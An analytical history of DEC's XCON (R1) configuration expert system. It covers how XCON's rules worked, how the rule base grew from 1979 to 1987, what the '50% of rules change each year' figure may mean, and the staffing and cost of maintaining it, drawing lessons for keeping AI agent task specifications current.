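# Rule changes and upkeep in DEC's XCON configuration system, and what they predict for agent task specifications

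## What XCON did and how its rules worked

XCON was a rule-based program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, used from 1980 to check customers' orders and work out how the parts of each computer fitted together. John McDermott wrote the first version at Carnegie Mellon University, where it was called R1; DEC named it XCON. It was an expert system, a program that holds specialists' working knowledge as explicit statements, in this case rules. DEC kept changing its products, so the rules had to change too. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and about half of them changed every year.

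People now write machine-checkable statements of what an AI agent should do on a website or in software, but the websites and software keep changing. XCON's history shows what one company had to do, over a long period, to keep a similar description correct.

### The job

DEC let customers choose from a long list of options for its processors, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind (McDermott, *The Formative Years*, 1981). The VAX-11/780, the first machine XCON handled, typically came with about 90 components, including cabinets, disk and tape drives, circuit boards, power supplies and cables. These components depended on one another. A board needed a slot with the right wiring and enough power, and a disk drive needed a controller, which could run only a limited number of drives.

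Polit, a DEC employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that before XCON, employees called technical editors read the orders, picked out combinations that would not work and wrote the assembly instructions. The editors were a bottleneck. DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job, but every attempt had failed. McDermott blamed the amount of knowledge the task requires, which ordinary programming tools handle badly. His explanation is slightly less reliable because he was offering the alternative, but Polit also reports many failed attempts.

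XCON took a purchase order and produced a corrected order and a set of diagrams, which a technician followed to assemble the machine. It had to check whether the order was complete, add whatever was missing, and decide where everything went. Completing the order and placing the components depended on each other, since the program might determine that an order needed another cabinet only when it ran out of room in the first. About 20% of the orders that one DEC plant received were incomplete.

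A sample order in McDermott (1980), in *R1*, the main technical report on the program, gives a feel for the work. The order had nineteen lines, which unpacked into 142 components. XCON added five parts. It also set aside two disk drives, because the one suitable controller on the order could run eight drives and the customer had ordered ten, and it printed a note that somebody had possibly forgotten a second controller. After that came front views of the cabinets, a slot-by-slot map of the circuit boards, a floor plan and a list of cables. The cable list was the weak part. XCON had no information about the customer's room, so it lined the equipment up in a row, and in one place it assigned a three-foot cable to a gap that it estimated at 27 feet. (A later version accepted room dimensions.)

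### Rules, working memory and the cycle

XCON was a production system, a program written as a collection of rules, with an interpreter that selects which rule runs next. It was first written in OPS4, a language from Carnegie Mellon. Each OPS4 rule is an IF-THEN statement with a list of conditions and a list of actions. The rules are stored in rule memory, which stays the same while the program runs. Working memory holds facts about the current order and changes constantly. It starts empty and fills with descriptions of the parts on the order, records of what XCON has connected to what, the results of small calculations, and markers for the current subtask.

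The interpreter repeats a three-step cycle. It first compares the rules' conditions with the contents of working memory and finds every rule whose conditions all hold. A rule can match in several ways at once, for instance when there are three identical drives to place. The interpreter then selects one match and carries out that rule's actions, which usually add, change or delete something in working memory. The change makes other rules match, and the cycle starts again. The process ends when no rule matches or when an action stops it. Over 20 sample orders, XCON averaged 1,056 cycles per order, at roughly 150 milliseconds per cycle.

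Often it made no difference which match the interpreter selected. When it did, XCON relied on a preference for the more specific rule. If one match used all the working-memory items that another used, plus at least one more, OPS4 picked the one with more items, on the assumption that its rule fit the situation more closely.

McDermott's rules for power supplies illustrate this preference. One rule applies to any module on the computer's main internal connection, and installs a power supply if one is available and the cabinet has room for it. A second rule applies only to Unibus adaptors, which also need a particular voltage regulator, part number H7101. When XCON comes to an adaptor and both a supply and a regulator are available, both rules match. The adaptor rule also matches on the regulator, so XCON chooses that rule and installs the two parts together. If no H7101 is available, a third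 rule adds one to the order. The five parts that XCON added to the sample order include an H7101, which this third rule presumably added.

This arrangement suited the way DEC's specialists talked. McDermott found that they described their work in the form "when doing this subtask, do that, unless". They were much worse at listing the exceptions on demand. When he pressed them for anything they had left out, they assured him there was nothing. Then they saw XCON's output, objected to it, and explained some condition that now seemed obvious to everybody. To make most corrections, McDermott found the rule that had gone wrong and asked what the expert would have done and how he would have known to do it. He then either changed the rule's conditions or split it in two, keeping the original for the ordinary case and adding a condition to the copy for the exception.

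OPS4 rules were hard to read. A condition was a list of symbols, and people who did not know the language needed someone to translate. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues moved XCON to OPS5, which kept the same cycle but let a condition name the property it tested, such as a voltage or a number of ports.

### One rule in plain words

McDermott printed the rule PUT-UB-MODULE-6 in all three of his early accounts of XCON, including his short conference paper, also titled *R1* (1980). The rule deals with the Unibus, a shared set of wires that connected disks, printers and terminals to the computer. A device on the Unibus needed a module, meaning one or more circuit boards. Modules went into backplanes, which were frames with four or nine slots. Backplanes went into boxes, and boxes into cabinets.

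The rule applies when XCON is putting Unibus modules into the backplanes of a box and has already chosen the next module to try. That module must be a multiplexer, which connects several terminals to the machine, and XCON must not yet have found space in the cabinet for its connection panel. Working memory must contain the type and number of slots the module needs, and a backplane of that type must have at least that many slots free. Working memory must also contain the backplane's position in the box and the electrical load already on it. If all these conditions hold, XCON switches to the subtask of checking panel space for a multiplexer.

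The rule handles an exception rather than placing a module. Most modules need slots and power, but a multiplexer also needs panel space in the same cabinet. Without a check for that space, XCON could have filled the slots with a board whose terminals had nowhere to plug in. In the trace of the sample order, XCON turns to this check one cycle after it starts trying to place the module.

The English version has eight conditions, while the OPS4 original has ten patterns. One of those patterns, a check that the module has a place in the preferred sequence, is missing from the English. McDermott warns that his translations lose information. This small gap probably matters to anyone who hopes to maintain formal rules by reading plain-language summaries of them.

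### Why XCON rarely had to backtrack

On average, about three different rules could follow any given rule, and XCON took some 800 steps on a typical order before it began printing. A program that guessed at each step and undid its mistakes would have wasted a great deal of time. McDermott had expected to build something like this, with some rules proposing a step and others testing it, but he found that he did not need the tests.

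This was possible because the information already in working memory was enough at each step to pick an acceptable next step, and because the decisions could be ordered so that each one affected only those not yet made. For example, whether a module can go in a certain backplane depends on how far along the Unibus that backplane lies, so XCON assigned boxes to cabinets before it placed any modules. McDermott called the method Match. He noted that novices at DEC did backtrack, often because they made decisions in the wrong order, and that experienced people backtracked less.

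Grouping the rules by subtask kept XCON's steps in order. There were six major subtasks: check the customer's order for gross errors, fill the processor cabinets, fill the Unibus cabinets, assign panels, lay out the floor, and choose cables. These broke down into smaller ones, about 84 in all, with about eight rules each. Every rule began with conditions that named its subtask and required that subtask to be the most recent active one, so only a few rules could run at any moment. Each subtask had one rule with no other conditions, which closed the subtask. Because more specific rules ran first, this rule ran only after every other matching rule had run.

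The exception was the sequence of modules on the Unibus. The best sequence sorts modules by interrupt priority and then by transfer rate, but following it can waste slots, and a box holds a limited number of backplanes. Fitting the modules in is a version of the bin-packing problem, for which nobody knew a method that avoids search. XCON tried the best sequence first if there seemed to be room. If that failed, it allowed small departures, then larger ones, and as a last resort it added another box to the order and began again. The first attempt worked on 18 of the 20 sample orders. The other two took three attempts each, and each rejected attempt used about 281 cycles.

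Match made XCON more efficient, as McDermott says. But XCON used knowledge to help produce its answer that another system would have used to test the answer. If a rule was wrong, XCON had no separate test at the end to catch it, and a person had to spot the mistake in the diagrams.

### Facts about parts lived elsewhere

In 1979 DEC supported about 420 parts for the VAX-11/780, of which some 180 were bundles made from the other 240. XCON needed about eight properties of each part, more than 3,300 facts in total. McDermott stored these facts in a component database, separate from the rules. XCON needed descriptions of the parts on an order and of any part it might have to add. It could look up a part by name or by a partial description, such as a power supply of a given voltage.

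The database entry for the disk controller in the sample order is typical. It lists the controller's class (Unibus module), whether DEC supports it, its interrupt priority and transfer rate, the six slots it needs, the current it draws, the load it puts on the Unibus, the type of cable it takes, and the number of drives it can run, which is eight. That limit left two of the order's drives over. The rules for matching drives to controllers do not contain the number, so if DEC had brought out an otherwise identical controller that ran sixteen drives, somebody would have had to add a database entry but would not have had to change the rules.

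DEC had no single source for the facts the database needed, and much of the information was not in machine-readable form. Filling the database therefore took about three person-months, as long as McDermott had needed to write the prototype program. What such a system requires from its database remained an open question for years, and Fox and McDermott (1985) returned to it in *The Role of Databases in Knowledge-Based Systems*, with XCON as one of three cases.

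Some rules also contained product details. The regulator rules name the H7101 by part number, and another rule has the limit of two memory controllers per system written into it. A new product could therefore require a quick database entry, a change to the rules, or both, depending on whether the rules mentioned what was new about it.

### Drift, upkeep and churn

Drift is a change, after a rule or specification is written, in the part of the world it describes. A new regulator is one example. A rule is stale if it was correct when written but drift has made it wrong. Many of XCON's early errors instead came from rules that had been wrong or incomplete from the start.

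Upkeep is all the work of keeping a system correct after release: finding errors, collecting facts, editing and testing. Polit thought it was probably the largest cost of an expert system and warned that a system nobody updates "will quickly become obsolete". At DEC, upkeep required a dedicated group.

Churn rate is the share of a rule base or specification that people change in a year. A churn figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts additions and deletions as well as edits. Churn also does not measure drift. McDermott admitted that the 84 rules for closing subtasks were unnecessary because one general rule could replace them. That replacement would have affected more than a tenth of the 772 rules XCON had in 1980, even if DEC's products had not changed.

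### What a task specification is, and why XCON is a fair comparison

A task specification is a machine-checkable statement of what an agent must achieve or avoid. For an agent that shops online, it might say that an order for the chosen printer is eventually placed and that no payment goes out until the user has approved the price. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes such statements as combinations of basic claims that are true or false at a given moment ("order placed"), the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and operators for time such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Logics with these time operators are called temporal logics, and according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), they have become the dominant specification language in work on verifying agents that run on language models. Checking an agent against a specification also requires a grounding, the code that decides whether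 "order placed" is true of the actual shop, and a task check, the program that applies the specification to what the agent did and returns pass, fail or a score. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which concerns robots that follow spoken-style instructions, claims correctness only relative to the specification, its grounding and the actions in the model.

*Agents as Software* (2026) divides the specification of agents into a model of how the agent computes, a logic for stating properties, and a stock of basic functions and claims about the domain. XCON's interpreter, rules and component database roughly correspond to these parts. In both cases, a formal text describes a world that other people keep changing, and their changes make the text inaccurate.

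XCON's rules differ from agent task specifications in two ways that matter. The rules had to build a correct configuration, while a task specification only has to recognise a good result, which ought to take less knowledge. But DEC made the products that its rules described, so XCON's maintainers could ask the company's engineers what was about to change. Someone who writes a specification for an agent on another company's website usually finds out afterwards. XCON is worth studying despite its age because its builders published how many rules they had, how much of the rule base changed and who did the work, in papers that run from 1980 to the end of the decade.

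## How the rule base grew, and what "half the rules change every year" measures

The dated counts of XCON's rules run from 1979 to 1987. McDermott's own accounts cover 1979 and 1980, when Carnegie Mellon did most of the programming. The main source for the next three years is *R1 Revisited*, by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 5 No. 3, 1984). The figures below for 1982 and November 1983 come second-hand from kube-dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history of expert systems that draws on that article. Its figures for April 1979 and December 1980 match the ones McDermott published, which is some reason to trust the later two. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the 1987 count and compares XCON with the successor that DEC was then writing in a new language, RIME.

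| Date | Rules | Component descriptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | fewer than 100 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | 420 | McDermott |
| April 1980 | 772 | 420 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | | McDermott |
| probably 1981 | about 1,000 | | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | | kube-dojo |
| probably mid-1983 | 2,500 | | Polit |
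| November 1983 | about 3,300 | 5,500 | kube-dojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | | Soloway and colleagues |

### Counts that seem to conflict

McDermott published two different rule counts for XCON in June 1980. He reports 772 rules in his conference paper, which he describes as an account of the program in that month, and about 500 in his 1981 history. Both are correct, because the conference paper condenses his April report and describes the original OPS4 program, while the 500 rules belong to the more compact OPS5 version.

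Another figure common in writing about expert systems, 2,500 rules, probably comes from Polit. He wrote that XCON had 2,500 rules "today" in a magazine issue dated winter 1985, but his article is an edited version of a talk he gave at a conference in 1983. The figure fits the middle of that year, since XCON had 2,000 rules in 1982 and 3,300 in November 1983. By winter 1985 it must have had well over 3,300, so dating the figure to 1984 or 1985 understates XCON's size by at least 800 rules.

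The counts also don't reflect a lot of work, because correcting an existing rule leaves the total unchanged. Between September 1979 and April 1980, the total rose only from about 750 to 772. During those months DEC tested XCON on 50 orders, a team of experts found 12 mistakes in its knowledge, and McDermott changed the rules responsible. DEC then ran more than 300 further orders, and he corrected the rules behind nine more bad configurations.

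### A steady 800 or 900 rules a year

From December 1980 to November 1983 XCON gained about 2,450 rules, or 840 a year. Over the next three to four years it gained another 2,900, or between 790 and 920 a year, depending on whether the 1987 count dates from January or from July, when the paper appeared. So the rule base grew by roughly the same number of rules each year for more than six years.

The rule base grew by nearly 60% a year up to late 1983 and by about 20% a year after that. The difference matters for the churn figure discussed later, because new rules made up a much larger share of DEC's changes in 1982 than in 1987.

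The component database grew faster than the rules did. It went from 420 descriptions in September 1979 to 5,500 in November 1983, about a thirteenfold increase, while the rules went from about 750 to about 3,300, a little more than a fourfold increase. If each description still held about eight facts, as in 1980, the database contained some 44,000 facts by the end of 1983. DEC therefore put much of the information XCON needed about new parts into the database, where it did not add to the rule count.

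### Special cases took more rules than the basic job

The prototype that McDermott showed DEC in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed and suggested that four or five more months would be enough to finish it. He met his deadline, but by then XCON had about 750 rules, so the prototype had held only a third of the rules it needed. This surprised McDermott, who concluded that XCON "needed twice as much knowledge to deal with special situations" as to do the basic task.

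When an expert objected to a configuration, McDermott could usually write several rules in response, especially early on. One corrected the mistake, and the others covered related points the expert had also mentioned. This helps explain why he could not have estimated the total number of rules in advance.

The two-to-one ratio is rough, and it probably overstates the share of exceptions, because some of the 500 extra rules were basic knowledge about types of component that the prototype could not handle at all. The ratio is also lower if one leaves out general rules, such as those for printing and counting. McDermott put the prototype at fewer than 200 rules about configuration itself and the April 1980 version at 480, which gives more than 1.4 new rules for each original one. He describes the increase as almost a tripling, which would make the ratio just under two.

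Even on the lower figures, anyone who budgets from a prototype risks underestimating how many rules the full system will need. XCON handled simple orders correctly with its first 250 rules, a third of what it needed for the full range of VAX-11/780 orders. By 1987, when it covered many more machines, those 250 rules would have been 4% of the total.

### The 350 rules of late 1980

McDermott breaks down XCON's growth by cause for one period. Between June and December 1980 the system went from about 500 rules to about 850, and his breakdown covers the whole increase.

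| Reason for the new rules | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Configuring incomplete orders a second time | 50 |
| Following a particular customer's requirements | 100 |
| Planning the floor layout | 100 |
| Supplying knowledge that problem reports showed was missing | 100 |

The second pass began in July 1980, when a manager at the assembly plant told McDermott that XCON was less helpful than it could be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building the program. But the plant assembled what it could from the parts the customer had ordered, and meanwhile asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. For about a fifth of orders, XCON's diagrams included parts the customer had not bought, so the technicians could not use the diagrams. McDermott and two DEC employees changed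 the program so that it noted which parts depended on something missing, set those parts aside, and configured the order again without them.

The plant then asked for help with what it called project orders, in which one customer buys a large number of almost identical systems. XCON's rules were written for typical use, but it was worth arranging these customers' machines to suit their needs, and a group at DEC wrote guidelines for doing so. New rules detected when a guideline applied and changed working memory to satisfy it. XCON's ordinary rules then continued from there.

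The new floor-layout rules came from a plan to use XCON in sales offices. The April 1980 version had 61 rules for this subtask, all written without information about the customer's room. A salesperson could supply that information. The new rules took the room's dimensions and the customer's placement wishes, and searched for an arrangement that satisfied both.

These three demands account for about 250 of the 350 rules. The other 100 filled gaps in what XCON already had to do. McDermott attributes none of the growth to a change in an existing DEC product, though some of the missing knowledge may have concerned parts that were new at the time. The growth in late 1980 is therefore mostly evidence that people wanted XCON to do more, and only weak evidence about drift. DEC would have needed most of these rules by December even if it had frozen its whole product line in June.

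The breakdown's four round figures add up to exactly 350, which leaves no rules for extending XCON to a second computer, the VAX-11/750. Two DEC employees did that work in October 1980, and the new machine had significantly different configuration constraints. Either the extension took very few rules or, more likely, McDermott's figures are too approximate to show it.

He also reports that the second pass and the customer requirements needed "virtually no change to the rules already there". The same was true of the growth in 1979. Early on, changing XCON mostly meant adding to it. If that had continued, a high churn figure would have been less worrying, because rules can be added without changing old ones. But by 1987, Soloway and colleagues were describing XCON as increasingly difficult to change.

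After 1980 DEC extended XCON to more of its products. According to kube-dojo, DEC added the VAX-11/730 and a small PDP-11 model in 1982. By November 1983 XCON could configure every system that DEC sold in significant volume. McDermott had expected the PDP-11, DEC's older line, to be harder than the VAX. In 1981 the PDP-11 had more than ten times as many supported components as the VAX, and looser constraints on how to combine them, which meant more rules. XCON's growth from 850 rules to 3,300 therefore reflects a much larger task. Nobody has published a breakdown by cause for these years like the one for late 1980.

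### Where the 50% figure comes from

The well-known churn figure appears in the abstract of the 1987 paper, where Soloway and colleagues write that XCON had 6,200 rules, "of which approximately 50% change every year". Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, gave a range of 40 to 50%. They had built a configurator for telephone equipment at AT&T and cited DEC's experience as a reason for using a different method.

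The two figures agree, but they probably come from a single source. Wright and colleagues attribute their range to a 1988 chapter by Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 paper. The chapter's full title, given in the references of Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), shows that it was about RIME. Both figures therefore go back to someone at DEC who was working on the replacement for XCON. She was in a good position to know how often the rules changed, but she was also arguing for a language that would make changes easier, and a high rate of change supported her argument.

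Wright and colleagues call the figure an estimate. Neither they nor the 1987 abstract defines "change" or gives the number of rules that DEC added, edited or deleted in any year. Wright and colleagues were also not close to the events. They date XCON's deployment to 1981, a year after DEC began using it regularly, and they put its size at "as many as" 6,000 rules "by some estimates", which is probably a rounding of 6,200.

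The 1987 figure covers rules, while the 1993 figure covers "product knowledge". The two agree if product knowledge means only the rules, but it may also include the component database. In November 1983 XCON had about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions, so on that reading most of the knowledge was outside the rules. Changing 40 to 50% of these 8,800 items would mean 3,500 to 4,400 changes a year. Many of those changes could have been simple database entries for new parts, which take much less thought than rule changes because they cannot interfere with other rules in the same way.

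What counts as one change is unclear even for rules alone. When McDermott split a rule to handle an exception, he added a rule and could leave the original unchanged. If the exception depended on a fact that XCON did not yet collect, he also had to add rules to collect it. One correction could therefore count as one change or several, and a program comparing the old and new rule bases might find no edited rules.

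### About 60 changes a week

On the simplest reading, half of 6,200 rules changed each year, which is 3,100 rules, or about 60 a week and 12 every working day. At 40%, the bottom of the later range, it is 2,480 a year, or 48 a week. These are averages, and DEC's changes presumably came in bunches when it released new products.

Some of those changes could have been growth. XCON gained between 790 and 920 rules a year in this period, so if additions count as changes, net growth accounts for about 25% to 30% of the 3,100. The remaining 2,200 or so must have been edits to old rules, deletions, or new rules that replaced deleted ones.

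The number of old rules DEC had to change or delete depends on how the yearly changes split among additions, edits and deletions. With net growth of 850 rules a year and 3,100 changes in total, if DEC deleted nothing, it added 850 rules and edited 2,250. At the other extreme, DEC replaced rules instead of editing them, and each replacement counted as one deletion and one addition. Additions and deletions then sum to 3,100 and differ by 850, so DEC added 1,975 rules and deleted 1,125.

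| What "change" covers | New rules | Old rules edited or deleted | Old rules affected, as a share of 6,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and deletions only | not counted | 3,100 | 50% |
| Additions and edits, with no deletions | 850 | 2,250 | 36% |
| Additions and deletions, with no edits | 1,975 | 1,125 | 18% |

The same figure could mean that DEC had to revisit half of its old rules each year or fewer than a fifth of them. The bottom row is an extreme case, and the top row best fits the wording of the abstract, in which the rules themselves change. The true share seems most likely to fall between the first two rows. If DEC counted each edit separately and edited some rules several times in a year, the number of different rules it changed would be even lower.

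The claim that half the rules change every year can be partly checked against XCON's earlier growth. Between the end of 1980 and November 1983, XCON gained rules at nearly 60% a year, measured against the number it had at the start of each year. If additions count as changes, they alone exceeded 50% in a typical year of that period. In the second half of 1980, the rule base grew by 70%. So the rate can't have been a constant 50% a year since 1980 unless DEC left additions out or measured them against the larger rule base at the end of the year, which lowers the 60% to about 37%. The figure is probably best taken as a rough description of XCON in the mid-1980s.

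By the lowest figures in the table, DEC still deleted about 22 rules a week and wrote 38 new ones, in a program where a mistake could send technicians the wrong diagram. The ambiguity affects how stable we should think the old rules were, but it barely weakens the conclusion that XCON needed constant attention.

### Evenly spread or concentrated

An annual rate also doesn't show whether DEC kept changing the same rules. If every rule had a 50% chance of changing each year, regardless of earlier changes, one rule in eight, or 775 of the 6,200, would be untouched after three years, and only about 190 after five.

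If half of the rules described things that DEC changed constantly and the other half described things it never changed, the annual rate would again be 50%, but 3,100 rules would still be exactly as first written after three years or even ten. The table below compares this case and the previous one with a milder split, in which 60% of the rules have a 75% chance of changing each year and the other 40% have a 12.5% chance. The table leaves out growth in the rule base.

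| Share of the original rules untouched after | Evenly spread | Partly concentrated | Fully concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 34% | 50% |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 28% | 50% |
| 5 years | 3% | 21% | 50% |

All three cases produce the same annual figure. To tell them apart, DEC would have needed a history for each rule, or at least a comparison of two versions of the rule base several years apart. If changes are spread evenly, maintainers have to understand the whole rule base and keep all of it easy to edit. But if changes are concentrated, maintainers can put the unstable part somewhere convenient and mostly leave the rest alone, as McDermott did on a small scale when he put facts about parts in a database.

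The make-up of the rule base in April 1980 suggests that changes were at least partly concentrated in certain kinds of rules. Of the 772 rules, 292 contained no knowledge of configuration. McDermott counted 106 of these that produced the printed output, 84 that closed subtasks, 54 that counted things and 48 that set up empty data structures. A new disk drive would be no reason to edit them. Among the other 480 rules, product changes probably most affected the 127 that dealt with missing prerequisites and the 156 that put components together. The rest started subtasks, fetched descriptions from the database or did calculations.

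The two exposed groups made up 37% of the rule base. If XCON had kept the same mix until 1987, DEC could have edited every rule in these groups each year and still changed less than half the rule base. The mix certainly shifted, since the 1980 rewrite removed many of the general rules. But the calculation suggests that an accurate 50% figure would have to include either new rules or edits to many rules that don't mention particular parts.

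McDermott also measured how often XCON used its rules. Excluding the output rules, about 31% fired on all 20 of his sample orders, about 32% fired on none, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. He called the rules that always fired the core knowledge of the task. Some of this core is probably stable, because any order involves opening cabinets and closing subtasks. But frequent use doesn't make a rule stable, since a rule that fires on every VAX-11/780 order may be the one somebody has to edit when DEC brings out a processor with a different cabinet.

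DEC's 50%, however DEC defined it, would not include stale rules that nobody had noticed, because churn counts only the changes people made. The roughly 210 rules that never fired were at risk of going stale this way. Most of them were presumably needed now and then, since McDermott thought a sample of 200 orders would have left very few unused. If a product change made one of these rules stale, XCON would go on producing correct diagrams until an order used it.

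## The people who kept XCON current, and what the work cost

XCON did not test its finished configurations, so people had to notice when a rule was wrong and fix it. In early 1980 two men did nearly all the fixing. By December DEC had a group of 12 for the job, most of whom did not write rules.

### The test that put XCON to work

DEC tested XCON in October and November 1979, before letting it take over work from the technical editors. The test used the 50 most recently booked orders, and six experts checked the results in batches of ten. According to McDermott, they spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the other 48, for a total of about 58 hours. If all six experts looked at every order, as his wording suggests, the test took nearly 350 hours of expert time, or about seven hours per order.

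The experts found 12 mistakes. They sent problems with the rules to McDermott at Carnegie Mellon, and problems with the component database to Vaidis Mongirdas, a DEC engineer. The two men made the corrections and reran the failed orders with the next batch. Later batches ran on a corrected program, so the total of 12 doesn't measure XCON's accuracy at any one moment.

XCON's mistakes are also hard to compare with human mistakes. Ten of the 12 concerned details that the technical editors never worked out on paper. XCON made two mistakes in 50 orders by the editors' standard, or four per hundred, but 24 per hundred by the standard of its own more detailed diagrams. The experts were still impressed, and thought XCON would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. DEC decided to use it regularly in at least one assembly plant and to extend it to the others as soon as it could.

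### From two people to twelve

In January 1980 the technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became XCON's "supervisor", checking each set of diagrams and passing the correct ones to the technicians. Mongirdas still fixed the database. McDermott still fixed the rules, but he did so on monthly visits to DEC, so a wrong rule could presumably stay wrong for weeks.

DEC had spent the first year worrying about whether XCON would work and given little thought to who would look after it. It then took several months to decide what a permanent group should do, where in the company it belonged and who should manage it. By May 1980 it had a plan for a group of 12. Arnold Kraft would manage it, three people would collect data about parts, five would maintain and extend the rules, and three would handle what DEC called process development. Seven of them had started by August and the rest by December.

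Process development was the vaguest of these jobs. XCON needed information from engineering, manufacturing and sales, and people in all three had to be able to use it. The process staff had to work out how information would get from one place to another. One of their first tasks was designing a form for reporting problems.

Only five of the 12 worked on rules, so estimating the staff for a system like this by counting its rule-writers would miss more than half of the group. Besides these 12, the work in 1980 involved the supervisors who checked XCON's output in each plant and the programmers at Carnegie Mellon, who did most of the development until the end of that year.

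### How an error got from the plant to the rule base

McDermott describes the route problem reports took but doesn't follow a particular one, so this example is invented. DEC starts selling a multiplexer that needs two connection panels instead of one. XCON puts the multiplexer's module in a cabinet with room for only one panel. The plant's supervisor sees that the second panel has nowhere to go, fills in the form and sends it to Kraft's group.

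The form goes first to Mongirdas, who has to decide whether the configuration is wrong and, if so, why. Several different faults could look the same from the factory floor. The supervisor may have misread the diagram, or somebody may have typed in the wrong part number. If the database wrongly lists the multiplexer as needing one panel, the data collectors correct the entry and the job is done. But if the entry is right and the panel-space rule always checks for just one panel, the report goes to one of the five rule maintainers.

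The maintainer, working with the engineers who collected the data, then found and corrected the rule. A correction could also mean redesigning a whole set of rules because the new knowledge interacted with old ones, according to *Expert Systems*, a review of three such projects by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986).

A later software change added another step to XCON's upkeep. In August 1980 XCON needed about 15 minutes of processor time for an average order, and DEC wanted less than two. The rule language, OPS5, was slow because it ran on top of Lisp, a programming language common in AI research, so DEC moved it to a faster language called Bliss. But Lisp had much better tools for finding errors, so by the mid-1980s the maintainers reportedly made their changes in the Lisp version and then transferred them to the Bliss version that the plants used.

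McDermott valued the reports because they amounted to a continuous test of XCON. DEC no longer needed six experts to spend an hour on each order, but it now discovered some mistakes in a working factory.

### What the problem reports were about

Between May and December 1980, supervisors filed reports on about 40% of the orders XCON processed. McDermott sorted the problems into five causes and found them "fairly evenly" spread. If each cause accounted for a fifth of the problems, and each report concerned a different order, the figures are as follows.

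| Cause | Share of reports | Reports per 100 orders | Who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong description of a part in the database | 20% | 8 | Data collectors |
| Incorrect rule | 20% | 8 | Rule maintainers |
| Missing rule | 20% | 8 | Rule maintainers |
| Error in the order data fed to XCON | 20% | 8 | Process staff |
| Misunderstanding by the person reporting | 20% | 8 | Process staff |

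About 40% of the reports came from problems with the rules and 20% from problems with the part data. The other 40% involved no fault in XCON, though half of those came from mistakes in what someone had typed in. The group therefore spent some of its time confirming that the program was not at fault. Mongirdas had to look at roughly 40 reports for every hundred orders, and about 16 of those required no change to the rules or the database.

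On these figures, XCON itself was at fault in about 24 of every 100 orders, so it configured at most about 76% correctly. This disturbed many people at DEC, who had expected after the validation that it would soon configure at least 90% correctly. But the six experts had found mistakes at the same rate in 1979. The match is partly luck, since the experts searched every diagram and the supervisors reported only what they noticed. Still, anyone who had looked at the rate of mistakes in the test, and not just at how easily McDermott fixed them, would have had less reason to expect 90%.

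XCON did much better between the two periods, with nine bad configurations among the 300-odd orders that followed the validation, or about three per hundred. In the later reports, rule problems came to about 16 per hundred. By then, McDermott's team had rewritten the whole program, the average order had become more complex, and more plants were using XCON. The form probably also encouraged supervisors to report things they would once have let pass. Because the rise has so many possible causes, it is weak evidence that changes in DEC's products had made the rules out of date. Some of the wrong part descriptions may have been out of date, but others were probably wrong when they were entered.

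McDermott's explanation is that XCON was inexperienced, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. He also worried that DEC's managers had not accepted that it would always make some mistakes, however long they maintained it. The worry was reasonable, since according to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC almost cancelled the project three times, partly because people had taken "expert system" to mean a program that would be expert immediately.

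John McDermott was calmer about this by 1984, when he spoke on a panel about inflated hopes for AI. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the panel discussion. Its first author is Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the discussion. John McDermott argued that users surprised by a system's mistakes would become better informed rather than turn away from it. DEC kept paying for XCON after the bad months of 1980, which supports him, but one company is not much evidence about others.

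### A year to train a maintainer

Of the five people who maintained the rules, some had programmed a lot and at least one had hardly programmed at all. Another, John Ulrich, had a strong background in AI. They took three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, and could then make sensible changes when a problem came up.

The group still depended on Carnegie Mellon after learning the language. Polit reports that DEC needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before it could take over. This fits McDermott's dates, since DEC began using the system regularly in January 1980 and he judged the group ready to do more than basic maintenance in January 1981, though some of its members had started only weeks before.

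Polit thought the group had been at a severe disadvantage because DEC had not chosen its members for their knowledge of AI. DEC then had the same problem with XSEL, a program that helped salespeople choose components before XCON configured them. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so DEC had to train other people for it.

DEC responded with a formal training programme that lasted slightly more than a year. Students took a 14-week introductory AI course taught by DEC staff and university researchers, then spent nine months as apprentices at a university or in one of DEC's own AI groups. DEC wanted them to be able to support expert systems and did not expect them to become researchers.

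XCON changed so fast that an apprentice who studied the rule base at the start of the year-long programme might have found much of it different by the end. The lasting gains were presumably skill in the language, knowledge of how the subtasks fitted together, and acquaintance with the engineers who knew what was changing. Staff with that experience would have been hard to replace. The project had already lost one such person in 1979, when Dick Caruso, the engineer who first broke the configuration task into subtasks for McDermott, moved to another job at DEC and Mongirdas replaced him.

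### More than fifty person-years

McDermott's early accounts give no detailed breakdown of the group after the plan for 12 people. The best guide to the next few years is a total from Bobrow and colleagues, who say DEC spent more than 50 person-years turning the prototype into XCON, while the program grew from 700 rules to about 3,500. Their total is still useful as a rough estimate, though they worked at Xerox and some of their details are loose. For instance, they say the prototype's database covered some 4,000 parts, about ten times McDermott's figure.

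XCON had about 3,300 rules in November 1983, so it probably reached 3,500 in early 1984. The group was still hiring for most of 1980 and can't have contributed more than about five person-years that year. The other 45 person-years would then fall between January 1981 and early 1984, an average of about 15 people at a time. DEC's staff for XCON apparently grew a little after 1980, but not nearly as fast as the rule base, which roughly quadrupled.

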